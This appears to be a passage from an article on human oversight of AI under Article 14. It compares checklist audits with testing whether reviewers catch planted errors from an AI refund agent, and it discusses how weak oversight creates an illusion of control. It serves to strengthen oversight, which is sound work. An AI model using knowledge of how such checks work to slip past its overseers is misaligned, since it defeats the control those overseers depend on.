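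The article sets no minimum catch rate and no method for testing whether oversight works. Langer and colleagues compare two options. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that overseers have had training, that someone has told them about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but a company could pass even if its overseers missed every error. The other option is to measure whether overseers who monitor the system for a set period detect faulty outputs, override them correctly and intervene when necessary.

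*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to prefer the second option. It defines effective oversight by its results, as oversight that leads to fewer and less severe harms. Badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A checklist that records only training and equipment could miss this problem.

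Langer and colleagues note that testing people's performance takes time and specialist knowledge, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff. Small companies would find such testing especially hard. The researchers suggest combining the methods, for example by testing performance when a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, companies could present almost any arrangement as compliant.

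Planted errors would make such testing cheaper, because overseers take the test during their normal work and a company can repeat it after every major change. However, planted errors cover only part of what Article 14 requires. A reviewer who spots every wrong refund may still not know how to stop the agent or handle its cases by hand, so the shop also needs drills for both.

Regulators could ask companies to report the number and kinds of errors they planted, how many their overseers caught, and how many correct outputs the overseers rejected. A company whose reviewers caught 29 of 29 realistic errors would have much stronger evidence of effective oversight than one whose reviewers had only signed a form saying they knew about automation bias.
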